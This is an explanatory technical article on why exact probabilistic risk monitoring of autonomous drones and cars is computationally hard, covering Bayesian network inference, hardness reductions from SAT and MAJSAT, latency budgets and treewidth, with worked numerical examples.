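# Complexity limits on exact probabilistic risk monitoring of autonomous systems in real time

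## What a probabilistic risk monitor has to compute

A runtime risk monitor observes a running system, such as a drone or an automated car, and outputs an estimate of the probability of harm, or an alarm when that estimate passes a threshold. Another component or a person uses this output to decide whether to brake, turn back or carry on. Engineers add monitors because testing before deployment cannot cover every situation the system will meet, and because the neural networks that now do much of the perception fail in ways that are hard to foresee.

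Many monitors contain a probabilistic model of how the surroundings, the sensors and the possible harms depend on one another. When readings arrive, they use the model to compute how likely harm is. This calculation is simple for a small model, but for a large and unrestricted one the exact answer may take longer to compute than a flight lasts. Theorists have proved that no general method avoids this unless some widely held conjectures are false. Approximating the answer with a guaranteed error bound is also intractable in the worst case. A designer whose monitor must meet a deadline therefore has to give something up, usually the generality of the model or the exactness of the answer.

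### Inputs, outputs and actions

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes an autonomous plane descending towards a runway that maintenance vehicles may cross. A perception module reports where a vehicle is, with errors that shrink as the plane gets closer. The monitor receives only the sequence of reports, not the true position, and must compute the risk of landing from them so that the plane can go around if the risk is too high.

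*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of scene and defines the monitoring problem. One set of variables describes the true state of the system, and the monitor can read only a separate set of observation variables. A risk function gives, for each true history, the probability that the system will violate its safety specification within the next h steps. A monitor is any function from sequences of observations to numbers between 0 and 1. The monitor that minimises expected squared error returns the expected risk given the observations, which is the sum of the risks of all true histories that could have produced the readings, each weighted by its probability given those readings. Junges and colleagues ask whether this sum exceeds a fixed threshold.

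A monitor's inputs depend on the hazard. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor that takes position measurements of a small quadrotor, some possibly falsified, and estimates the probability that the quadrotor enters a no-fly zone or the margin around it. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) monitor the object detector of a self-parking car. Their inputs mostly describe the surroundings: rain, snow, light, road surface, and fog in five grades, the worst being visibility under 60 metres. Their monitor outputs a variance with each estimate so that the rest of the system can take the estimate's uncertainty into account.

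Some engineers also include severity in the output, defining risk as likelihood times severity. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) consider a 7 kg drone that carries emergency medical equipment over a city. They rate a road accident caused by the drone as worse than an impact on a pedestrian, because a road accident can kill several people. When harm is a single yes-or-no event, the risk is just its probability.

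The same drone has several responses, depending on the failure. It hovers if an external service drops out for a moment. If the loss is permanent, it returns to base when navigation still works and makes an emergency landing when it doesn't. If an emergency landing is also unsafe, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. During an emergency landing, the monitor checks the zone that a neural network has picked, and the drone lands, tries again or aborts depending on the result. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the monitor instead acts on a car's planner, rejecting any command that would lead outside a region of admissible states.

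Someone has to choose the probability of harm at which the monitor raises an alarm. Setting this threshold too low causes needless aborted landings, while setting it too high lets dangerous landings go ahead. If aborting a landing avoids the harm entirely, the right threshold for an operator who considers the harm 200 times as bad as an abort is 1/200, or 0.005.

### Joint distributions and Bayesian networks

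To compute risk, the monitor needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete combination of the variables' values. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, but thirty have about a billion, too many to estimate one by one from data.

A Bayesian network specifies the same distribution with far fewer numbers. It is a directed acyclic graph (following the arrows never leads back to the start) with one node per variable. Each node has a table of probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of these tables, as Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, sets out:

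Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × Pr(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

If none of the thirty variables has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough. The modeller reduces the count by leaving out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable does not depend directly on another.

Evidence is the set of values observed so far. Exact inference computes the probability that the model assigns to a query given the evidence, without approximation error. The result is exact only relative to the model, so if the model's tables are wrong, the computed risk is wrong too.

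Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Circuits*, call a family of models tractable for a class of queries when exact answers take time at most polynomial in the size of the model. Bayesian networks meet that standard if the query fixes the value of every variable, because the answer is then the product of one entry from each of the network's probability tables. A risk monitor can never fix every value, because the harm it has to predict has not happened yet and other variables are usually hidden.

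### A landing drone, worked by hand

Designers do use Bayesian networks for landing decisions. *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes one that picks a forced-landing site for a drone, with risk to civilians as the most important of three criteria. A toy version needs four yes-or-no variables:

- F, there is fog: probability 0.2.
- P, there is a person in the landing zone: probability 0.05.
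- D, the person detector raises an alarm. This depends on both F and P. With a person present the probability is 0.95 in clear air and 0.6 in fog. With nobody there it is 0.02 in clear air and 0.1 in fog.
- H, the landing causes harm: probability 0.3 if there is a person and 0.001 if not.

The arrows run from F and P to D, and from P to H, so

Pr(F, P, D, H) = Pr(F) × Pr(P) × Pr(D | F, P) × Pr(H | P).

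Before the detector reports, the risk is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.016. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.005, the risk exceeds it, and the drone should not land without a detector report.

Now the detector runs and raises no alarm. Whether there is fog and whether a person is present are both hidden, so there are four situations to consider. Each situation's weight is its prior probability times the probability that the detector raises no alarm in it.

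| Situation | Prior | Probability of no detector alarm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, person | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0040 |
| Fog, nobody | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.1710 |
| Clear, person | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0020 |
| Clear, nobody | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.7448 |

The weights add up to 0.9218, which is the probability of seeing no alarm at all. The two rows with a person add up to 0.006, so the probability of a person given no alarm is 0.006 / 0.9218, or about 0.0065. The risk is then 0.0065 × 0.3 + 0.9935 × 0.001, or about 0.0029. This is under the threshold, so the drone may land.

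Then a visibility sensor reports fog. The two clear rows drop out and the remaining weights add up to 0.175. The probability of a person rises to 0.004 / 0.175, about 0.023, and the risk rises to about 0.0078, which is over the threshold, so the monitor raises its alarm. The risk rises because the detector misses 40 per cent of people in fog and only 5 per cent in clear air, so the absence of a detection is much weaker evidence that nobody is there. Fog in this model does not itself injure anyone or make a person more likely to be there. If the sensor had reported clear air, the risk would have fallen to about 0.0018.

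The table has four rows because two relevant variables were hidden. Each further hidden yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows. At a billion rows a second, a monitor that lists them all takes about a millisecond for twenty hidden variables, a second for thirty and thirteen days for fifty. Better procedures use the graph's structure to avoid listing every row, and their running time depends on treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree.

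### The questions a monitor may face

The drone needed the probability of one event, but a monitor may face other questions about the same distribution, and they differ in difficulty.

| Query | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | How probable is this event, given the evidence? | How likely is it that a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van? |
| Threshold query | Does that probability exceed a fixed value? | Is the risk of landing now above 0.005? |
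| Most probable explanation (MPE) | Which joint assignment to all the unobserved variables is likeliest? | What is the likeliest complete account of the position and intention of every car at a junction, and of which sensors have failed? |
| Marginal MAP | Which assignment to some chosen variables is likeliest, with the other unobserved variables summed out? | What are the two nearest cars most likely to do, whatever the rest of the traffic does? |
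| Probability of a formula or a count | How probable is an event defined by a logical condition on several variables? | How likely is it that at least two of the vehicles ahead brake? |

The names vary between authors. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, uses MAP for what the table calls marginal MAP, while Choi and colleagues use MAP for MPE.

An MPE is a poor substitute for a risk figure. If the drone's detector raises an alarm, the most likely complete explanation is clear air, a person in the zone and no harm, with a probability of about 0.34. Yet the risk is 0.17, more than thirty times the threshold. Harm is usually less likely than no harm even in dangerous situations, so a monitor that used only the most likely explanation would seldom raise an alarm. MPE and marginal MAP are more useful for diagnosis, such as deciding which fault to act on after an alarm.

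The last row of the table differs from the first because the event is not a single setting of some variables. Choi and colleagues give the example of a commuter who cares whether any street on the route has a traffic jam. For "at least two of ten vehicles brake", 1,013 of the 1,024 combinations qualify. The monitor can compute the probabilities of the other 11 and subtract their sum from 1, but for "at least five of ten", hundreds of combinations qualify and hundreds do not. The modeller can add variables that keep a running count, but this makes the network larger.

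Darwiche adds another query that suits monitors well, the same-decision probability, which is the probability that a further observation would leave the present decision unchanged. With no detector alarm, the drone's risk is 0.0029 and the decision is to land. Only fog would reverse that decision. Given no alarm, the probability of clear air is 0.7468 / 0.9218, so the probability that the decision would stay the same after reading the visibility sensor is about 0.81. A designer could use that figure to judge whether the reading is worth waiting for.

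### Latency budgets and the worst case

Waiting is a problem because the drone keeps descending. Ermedahl and Engblom write in a chapter on execution times that correct behaviour in a real-time system depends on when the result arrives as well as on what it is. A monitor's latency budget is the longest it can take to produce a result that is still useful.

The physics of the machine determines how much time a monitor has to compute. A car's side airbag, for example, must react in under 10 milliseconds (Wilhelm, *Static Timing Analysis of Hard Real-Time Systems*). *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) puts strict deadlines for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery, in the tens of milliseconds. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration of the open-source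 driving software Autoware in which working out the car's position has a deadline of 20 ms, control runs on a 30 ms timer and perception runs on a 100 ms timer. A monitor that depends on perception has only the time left after perception finishes.

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network …*, give the stopping distance of a car at speed v, with maximum deceleration a and a delay L between sensing and acting:

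d = v² / 2a + vL

At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the first term is 25 metres, and every 100 ms of delay adds 2 metres. In their simulated town driving, the effect was much more abrupt than the formula suggests. With delays up to 100 ms, the cars completed at least 92 per cent of their routes. At 200 ms they completed at most 8 per cent, and collisions occurred in 83 to 100 per cent of runs. Each configuration had only twelve runs, and the interval between commands grew with the delay, so the delay at which performance collapsed is probably specific to that controller. A monitor that can trigger braking adds its own latency to the same control loop.

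A real-time risk monitor should be judged by how often it misses its deadline, not by its average speed. A monitor that answers ten times a second and meets its deadline 99.9 per cent of the time misses it about once every 100 seconds. Yano and Azumi note that execution time in driving software depends strongly on the number of objects, the density of the laser scan and the complexity of the scene. Misses therefore tend to cluster in crowded scenes, where a risk estimate also matters most.

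Inference time covers only the call to the model, so it can rule a model out but cannot show that the model is fast enough. In a field test, *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set candidate driving models a deadline of 1.2 seconds. One of them, DriveVA, met the deadline on median inference time. But every plan it produced was late when measured end to end, which included the input path before the call and the publishing of the plan after it.

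A designer wants to know the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting states. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that running the program many times and taking the maximum generally underestimates the worst case, because nobody knows which input produces it. Intuition about the hardware is also unreliable. On one Motorola processor, a cache miss, which normally causes a delay, shortened the total time because it stopped the chip from fetching instructions down the wrong branch. A guarantee requires analysis that puts an upper bound on the time, and such analysis works only for programs written in a restricted style, with bounds on their loops and recursion.

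Even this is difficult on the hardware of a modern automated car. Yano and Azumi consider a single fixed bound too pessimistic for processors with many cores and graphics accelerators, but a safety margin added to measured maxima may still be too small. Rare deadline misses will happen, so the car needs a fallback such as an emergency stop. The cautious rule for a risk monitor is to treat a late answer as an alarm, so any overrun can cause a false alarm.

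### Complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theory describes how the amount of computation grows with the size of the input, which for a Bayesian network is the total size of its probability tables. Polynomial growth, such as the square or cube of that size, counts as manageable, unlike exponential growth, in which each extra variable may double the computation.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one may mean searching through exponentially many. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem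 in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most theorists believe they do.

\#P (read "sharp P") is the counting version of NP. The task is to count the settings that make the formula true, whereas SAT only requires deciding whether there is one. PP is the corresponding class of yes-or-no problems, and its standard example is deciding whether more than half of all settings make the formula true. If each setting has a weight, adding up the weights of the settings that satisfy the formula is called weighted model counting. The drone calculation had the same form, a sum of weights over the rows consistent with the evidence.

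Counting solutions appears to be much harder than finding one. *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) cites Toda's theorem that a polynomial-time machine able to get the answer to any PP question in one step could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP near the bottom. The same paper classifies the monitor's queries. The decision version of MPE, whether some complete assignment is more probable than a given value, is NP-complete. The probability of any one assignment is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in choosing the assignment. Computing a posterior probability is #P-complete. The threshold query is PP-complete, so a monitor that only has to determine whether the risk is above 0.005 still has to count. Marginal MAP requires both choosing and counting, and is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems in NP for a machine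 that can get PP answers in one step. Darwiche places the same-decision probability higher still, in PP^PP.

All of these are worst-case results, meaning that no algorithm is fast on every network unless P equals NP or some similar collapse occurs. Inference on a particular network can still be fast, and the drone's network needs four rows. Worst-case execution time is a different measure. It is the longest that one program can take on one network, over all the readings and processor states it may encounter, and an engineer who has already fixed the network can try to bound it directly. The complexity results matter to anyone who wants a single inference program to meet a deadline on whatever network a customer supplies.

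## Why exact inference is intractable in general

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, the first such proof according to *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010). He showed how to convert any logical formula, in polynomial time, into a network in which a single probability determines whether the formula can be satisfied. An exact inference algorithm that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P equals NP.

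### Turning a formula into a network

The proof starts from 3SAT, a version of SAT that is also NP-complete. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins up to three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For a formula with n variables, the construction goes as follows:

1. For each variable, add a node without parents that is true with probability 0.5, like a fair coin.
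2. For each clause, add a node whose parents are the variables in that clause. The node is true with probability 1 if its parents' values satisfy the clause, and with probability 0 if they don't.
3. Link the clause nodes with a chain of AND nodes. The first AND node has the first two clause nodes as parents. Each later one has the previous AND node and the next clause node as parents, and is true exactly when both of them are. The last node in the chain is the output.

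Tossing all the coins picks one of the 2ⁿ possible assignments, each with probability 1/2ⁿ. The rest of the network involves no chance, so the output is true exactly when the chosen assignment satisfies every clause. Adding up the probabilities of those assignments gives

Pr(output is true) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ

This is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The network for the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) has three coin nodes for a, b and c, two clause nodes, and one AND node, which is also the output.

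| a | b | c | a or b | not a or c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
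| true | true | true | true | true | **true** |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the output is true with probability 0.5.

The proof needs the chain in step 3 because it only works if translating the formula into a network is quick. A single AND node with all the clauses as parents would need a table with a row for every combination of their values, which for 40 clauses is about a trillion rows. Writing down the network would then take exponential time. With the chain, a clause node needs at most eight numbers and an AND node needs four. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of 899 nodes and fewer than 5,000 numbers. Listing the formula's 2¹⁰⁰ assignments at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

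The proof uses a simple query, which is whether a probability is above zero given no evidence. For a monitor, this means determining whether harm is possible at all. Because the query involves no evidence, restricting which sensors can report would not make the problem easier.

### Computing a probability means counting

If an inference program returns the exact probability, multiplying it by 2ⁿ shows how many solutions the formula has, not just whether it has any. In the example, the number is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Exact inference is therefore at least as hard as counting a formula's solutions, which makes it #P-hard. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) credits this result to a 1996 paper by Dan Roth.

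Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negations. Yet Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable, even when the clauses are very short and each variable appears only a few times.

A traffic monitor could run into exactly this problem. Suppose that four vehicles, a, b, c and d, approach a junction, and that each gives way with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The path of a crosses those of b, c and d, and the path of b also crosses that of c. A crossing is safe if at least one of the two vehicles gives way, so the junction is safe when

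(a or b) and (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c)

holds, where each letter means that the vehicle gives way. If a gives way, only the crossing of b and c remains. Three of the four combinations for b and c make it safe, and d can do either, which gives six safe outcomes. If a does not give way, the other three all must, which gives one more. The junction is safe in 7 of 16 outcomes, so the risk is 9/16, or about 0.56.

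A collision is clearly possible and clearly avoidable. Computing its probability is harder, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing so with hundreds of vehicles and arbitrary crossings. The network for this problem has only two layers, with the vehicles on top and the crossings below. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Lecture notes: Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, use the same four-clause formula to illustrate that inference stays hard in two-layer networks of fair coins and "or" nodes.

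### The alarm decision

A monitor that only raises an alarm has to decide whether the risk exceeds a threshold. In the worst case, this is hardly easier than computing the risk exactly, because the threshold query is PP-complete.

The hardness follows from nearly the same construction, applied to the standard PP-complete problem, MAJSAT, which is the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Park and Darwiche build a network with one node for each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula, which handles formulas of any shape. The output's probability is above 0.5 exactly when the answer to MAJSAT is yes.

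The same argument works for other thresholds. For the landing drone's threshold of 0.005, we can add another coin that comes up true with probability 0.01 and define harm as both this coin and the output being true. The risk is then 0.01 times the probability that the output is true, so it exceeds 0.005 exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

The difficulty arises when the proportion of satisfying assignments is close to one half. In (a or b) and (not a or c), exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, so the answer to MAJSAT is no, but one more satisfying assignment would make it yes. With 50 variables, a single assignment shifts the probability by about 10⁻¹⁵. Kwisthout (2011) points out in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* that a majority vote over random trials cannot reliably detect such a small majority unless the number of trials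 is exponential, in which case one might as well check every assignment.

To show that the threshold query is no harder than PP, Kwisthout and de Campos describe a fast random procedure that leans towards the right answer. It draws a value for every variable, parents before children, using the probabilities in the tables. If harm occurs in the sample, it answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + (1 − q)ε, where q is the threshold and ε a small positive number. Otherwise it answers "yes" with probability 1/2 − qε. If the true risk is p, the overall probability of "yes" is

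1/2 + (p − q)ε

which is above one half exactly when the risk is above the threshold. Before its detector reported, the landing drone faced a risk of about 0.016. With ε = 0.5, the procedure would answer "yes" with probability 0.5055. That is the right answer, but by a margin that a single run cannot reveal.

### Explanations instead of probabilities

The same small formula shows how the difficulty changes with the query.

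| Query about the network | Question about the formula | Answer for (a or b) and (not a or c) | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, as a yes-or-no question: does any complete assignment with a true output have a probability above 0? | Does any assignment satisfy it? | Yes, four do, with probability 1/8 each | NP-complete |
| Threshold query: is the output's probability above 0.5? | Do more than half of the assignments satisfy it? | No, exactly half do | PP-complete |
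| Exact probability of the output | How many assignments satisfy it? | 4 of 8, so 0.5 | #P-hard |
| Marginal MAP, as a yes-or-no question: does some value of b, together with a true output, have a probability above 1/4? | Is there a setting of b for which more than half of the settings of a and c satisfy it? | Yes: with b true, 3 of 4 do | NP^PP-complete |

Shimony gave the first hardness proof for MPE in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994). According to Kwisthout, the proof holds even when every variable is binary and no node has more than two parents or two children.

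MPE becomes as hard as the threshold query if the monitor must also determine how probable the best explanation is given the evidence. Kwisthout reports that deciding whether any complete explanation has a probability above a given value, given the evidence, is PP-complete. Calculating that probability requires dividing by the probability of the evidence, and computing the probability of the evidence is itself an inference problem. Finding the most probable explanation does not require the division, because dividing every candidate's probability by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

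The time needed to solve marginal MAP depends heavily on the number of candidates and the time it takes to compute each one's probability. Suppose that a monitor must find the most likely joint manoeuvre of the two nearest cars and that each car has four options. There are only 16 candidates, so 16 probability calculations are enough. If only a few variables need summing out, each calculation is short, and Park and Darwiche show that the problem is then in NP. They also prove that marginal MAP remains NP-complete on polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two nodes. On polytrees whose nodes have few parents, posterior probabilities and MPEs take only polynomial time to compute.

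Park and Darwiche warn that computing the most probable explanation (MPE) instead, and reading off the variables of interest, usually gives the wrong answer in fault diagnosis. Suppose a sensor is healthy with probability 0.6. If it is healthy, a hidden signal is equally likely to be at any of three levels, and if it is broken, the signal is stuck at one level. Each complete explanation with a healthy sensor then has probability 0.2, while the one with a broken sensor has probability 0.4. The MPE is therefore that the sensor is broken, although the sensor is more likely to be healthy.

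### Noisy models

Sensors and road users are noisy, and exact inference remains intractable in general even without the strict logic these constructions rely on. If no table contains a zero, every outcome is possible, so checking whether harm is possible becomes trivial, but computing exact probabilities remains hard. Park and Darwiche prove that marginal MAP remains NP^PP-complete in two-layer networks even when every table entry must lie within a fixed distance of 0.5, however small that distance is. If a program could compute the probability of any given partial assignment in such networks in polynomial time, marginal MAP on them would be in NP, and NP^PP would equal NP. Noise can help with approximation, although approximation is also intractable in general.

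### One network or every network

A more serious objection is that the theorems concern algorithms that accept any network, which most engineers don't need. If a drone carries one network that never changes, the input size is fixed, and the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth does not apply. With 20 yes-or-no sensors that always report, about a million sets of readings are possible. The designer can compute the risk for each set before deployment, over weeks if necessary, and the monitor can then look up the answer. But a fixed network with 400 sensors has too many sets of readings to store, and the theorems do not establish whether inference on it would be slow.

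Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, make this distinction precise for networks that a program generates from a template. A template states rules for kinds of objects, and the program applies them to a list of individual objects, called the domain. Cozman and Mauá measure complexity in three settings:

- The template, the query and the domain are all part of the input.
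- The template is fixed, while the query and the domain vary.
- The template and the query are both fixed, and only the domain varies.

In their example, the template has one variable per student for whether the student is a fan of a band, and one per ordered pair of students, self-pairs included, for whether they are friends. Two students give six nodes. A driving model built the same way, with road users in place of students, would have 110 nodes for ten road users and 2,550 for fifty. The network the monitor must solve therefore grows with the number of road users, even if the template is only a few lines long and never changes.

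The junction model has a single rule, that a crossing is safe if at least one of the two vehicles gives way. The scene determines which vehicles are present and which paths cross. If any pattern of crossings can occur, the scenes can produce every formula made of two-variable clauses without negation, and counting the solutions of those formulas is #P-hard. No program can then compute the exact risk for every scene in polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. A designer who tests the monitor only on small scenes is unlikely to notice this, because with ten vehicles even a program that lists every combination of vehicles giving way is fast.

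Writing a separate program for each number of vehicles would not make exact inference tractable if each program still had to handle every network of its size. Theorists call such a collection of programs a non-uniform algorithm. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) explain in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* that ruling out an efficient one requires assuming that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but they report that theorists believe it just as firmly.

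Growth alone does not make a model intractable. Cozman and Mauá find that complexity ranges from polynomial to exponential, depending on the language of the template. Real roads limit which paths can cross, and the theorems do not show that the hard patterns ever occur on them. A designer can also cap the size of the scene. For example, a monitor that considers only the fifteen nearest vehicles has at most 32,768 combinations to check at the junction, but it will miss any danger from vehicles farther away.

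Without a cap, the amount of computation depends largely on how the variables connect. If each new vehicle interacts only with the one ahead of it, as in a single lane of traffic, computation grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. If every vehicle can affect every other, treewidth grows with the number of vehicles. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can perform exact inference on arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time.

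## How treewidth sets the cost of exact inference

Listing every combination of hidden values repeats a lot of arithmetic, because many combinations share the same factors. Variable elimination avoids this by summing out one hidden variable at a time and storing each result in a table. The time and memory it needs depend mainly on the largest table it builds, and the network's treewidth determines how small that table can be.

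### Summing out one variable at a time

Take the landing drone again, with no alarm from its person detector. Its network has four variables: fog (F), a person in the zone (P), the detector's output (D) and harm (H). Only the tables for F and D involve fog. The monitor multiplies these two and adds up the results for fog and clear air:

- with a person: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12
- with nobody: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.964

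Fog has now dropped out of the problem, leaving a table with two entries. The monitor sums out P in the same way:

- harm: 0.05 × 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.964 × 0.001 = 0.0027
- no harm: 0.05 × 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.964 × 0.999 = 0.9191

Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives 0.0029, the same risk as the four-row table gave.

With two hidden variables, elimination saves almost no work. It saves far more in a single lane of fifty vehicles, each with a hidden yes-or-no state that depends only on the vehicle ahead. Eliminating the states from front to back takes fewer than 200 multiplications, while listing all the rows would take thirteen days.

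The order of elimination affects the size of the tables. If the drone's monitor had summed out P first, the resulting table would have covered both F and H, with four entries instead of two. The difference can be much greater in larger networks. Suppose fog affects twenty sensors, each with a hidden yes-or-no condition and an observed reading. Summing out the sensors' conditions first produces only tables with two entries, while summing out fog first produces a table over all twenty conditions, with about a million entries.

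### From the network to a tree of tables

To find a good order, an inference program uses the moralised graph, which it makes by joining every two parents of the same child with a line and then removing the arrowheads. In the drone's network, F and P are both parents of the detector's output D, so a line joins them. The graph becomes a triangle of F, P and D, with H attached to P. The line between F and P is needed because a detector report makes fog and people dependent. Once the detector had raised no alarm, learning about the fog changed the probability of a person.

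A tree decomposition groups the variables into overlapping sets, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. It must meet three conditions:

- Every variable is in at least one bag.
- Any two variables joined by a line are together in at least one bag.
- The bags containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1. The drone's graph has a decomposition of width 2, with bags {F, P, D} and {P, H}. No decomposition has a smaller width, because F, P and D are all joined to one another and so must share a bag. The graph's treewidth is therefore 2.

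The junction-tree method keeps a table for each bag. It passes sums from bag to bag towards one end of the tree and then back again, after which the posterior probability of every variable can be read off. Kwisthout and colleagues report that most Bayesian network software uses this method or a variant of it. For n variables with d values each and a decomposition of width w, it takes roughly

n × d^(w+1)

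steps. The cost is therefore linear in the number of variables and exponential in the width.

Evidence can reduce the computation needed for exact inference, because an observed variable has only one possible value and no longer enlarges any table. Once the drone's detector has reported, the hidden part of the graph is the path F–P–H, which has treewidth 1. Inference can also drop a variable that has no children and is neither observed nor queried, because its probabilities add up to one. But evidence is not guaranteed to simplify the network if the monitor's sensors may fail to report.

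### What fits into 100 milliseconds

The table below gives the size of a single bag's table for yes-or-no variables. The figures are based on an assumed rate of a billion entries a second and an assumed size of eight bytes per entry.

| Treewidth | Entries in the largest table | Time for that table | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 2 microseconds | 16 kB |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 2 milliseconds | 17 MB |
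| 25 | 67 million | 67 milliseconds | 537 MB |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 2.1 seconds | 17 GB |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 37 minutes | 18 TB |

With a latency limit of 100 milliseconds, a single table can be processed in time at treewidth 25 but not at 26. A network usually has many bags, and if fifty of them have the maximum size at treewidth 20, the calculation takes about 105 milliseconds, just over the limit. Variables with more values lower the feasible treewidth. With four values each, a single table has 67 million entries at treewidth 12.

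A processor a thousand times as fast raises the treewidth that a monitor can handle by only about ten for yes-or-no variables and about five for variables with four values.

### Scenes that raise treewidth

Suppose a monitor divides the ground into square cells, and whether a cell is occupied depends on its neighbours. *Parameters Tied to Treewidth* (2013) proves that a k-by-k grid has treewidth at least k. Sweeping across the grid cell by cell achieves a width of exactly k, because the program only has to store the states of the k cells along the boundary of the part it has finished. At a billion entries a second, a 17-by-17 grid takes about 76 milliseconds, an 18-by-18 grid about 170 milliseconds, and a 50-by-50 grid 178 years. The shape of the area matters more than its size. A strip 5 cells wide and 1,000 long has twice as many cells as the 50-by-50 grid but takes about a third of a millisecond.

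Giving each variable few parents does not guarantee a low treewidth. In a grid, each cell can have just two parents, the cell above and the cell to the left, and the treewidth still grows with the side of the grid. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, people who build networks try to keep treewidth low by limiting the number of parents. This does avoid the large bags that variables with many parents force, because moralising joins all of a variable's parents to one another.

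Exact inference is harder when road users interact pairwise. If the hidden states of k road users are all joined to one another, they must share a bag, so the treewidth is at least k − 1. If each road user can go straight, turn left, turn right or stop, the joint table for ten of them has about a million entries, which is manageable. At a billion entries per second, processing the table takes 67 milliseconds for thirteen road users, 268 milliseconds for fourteen and 18 minutes for twenty. A shared child, such as a variable for whether two road users collide, joins their states in the moralised graph even if neither influences the other's behaviour.

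Exact inference takes less computation when few vehicles interact directly. At the four-vehicle junction described earlier, a's path crosses all the others, but d's crosses only a's. The monitor can compute the probability that every crossing is safe by summing out d first, then c, without ever building a table that covers all four vehicles. The graph of vehicles has treewidth 2, but it would have treewidth 3 if every path crossed every other. Adding time increases the computation, because road users who never interact directly can still become dependent through others.

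### A lower bound from constraint satisfaction

Junction trees are exponential in treewidth, but a cleverer method might not be. Kwisthout and colleagues set out to rule this out for the simplest query, whether a probability is above zero. Let B be a network, ‖B‖ its size in bits, G its moralised graph and w the treewidth of G. They prove that if some algorithm answers this query on arbitrary networks in time

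f(G) × ‖B‖^o(w / log w)

for some computable function f, then the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. The expression o(w / log w) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than w / log w. The ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time subexponential in n.

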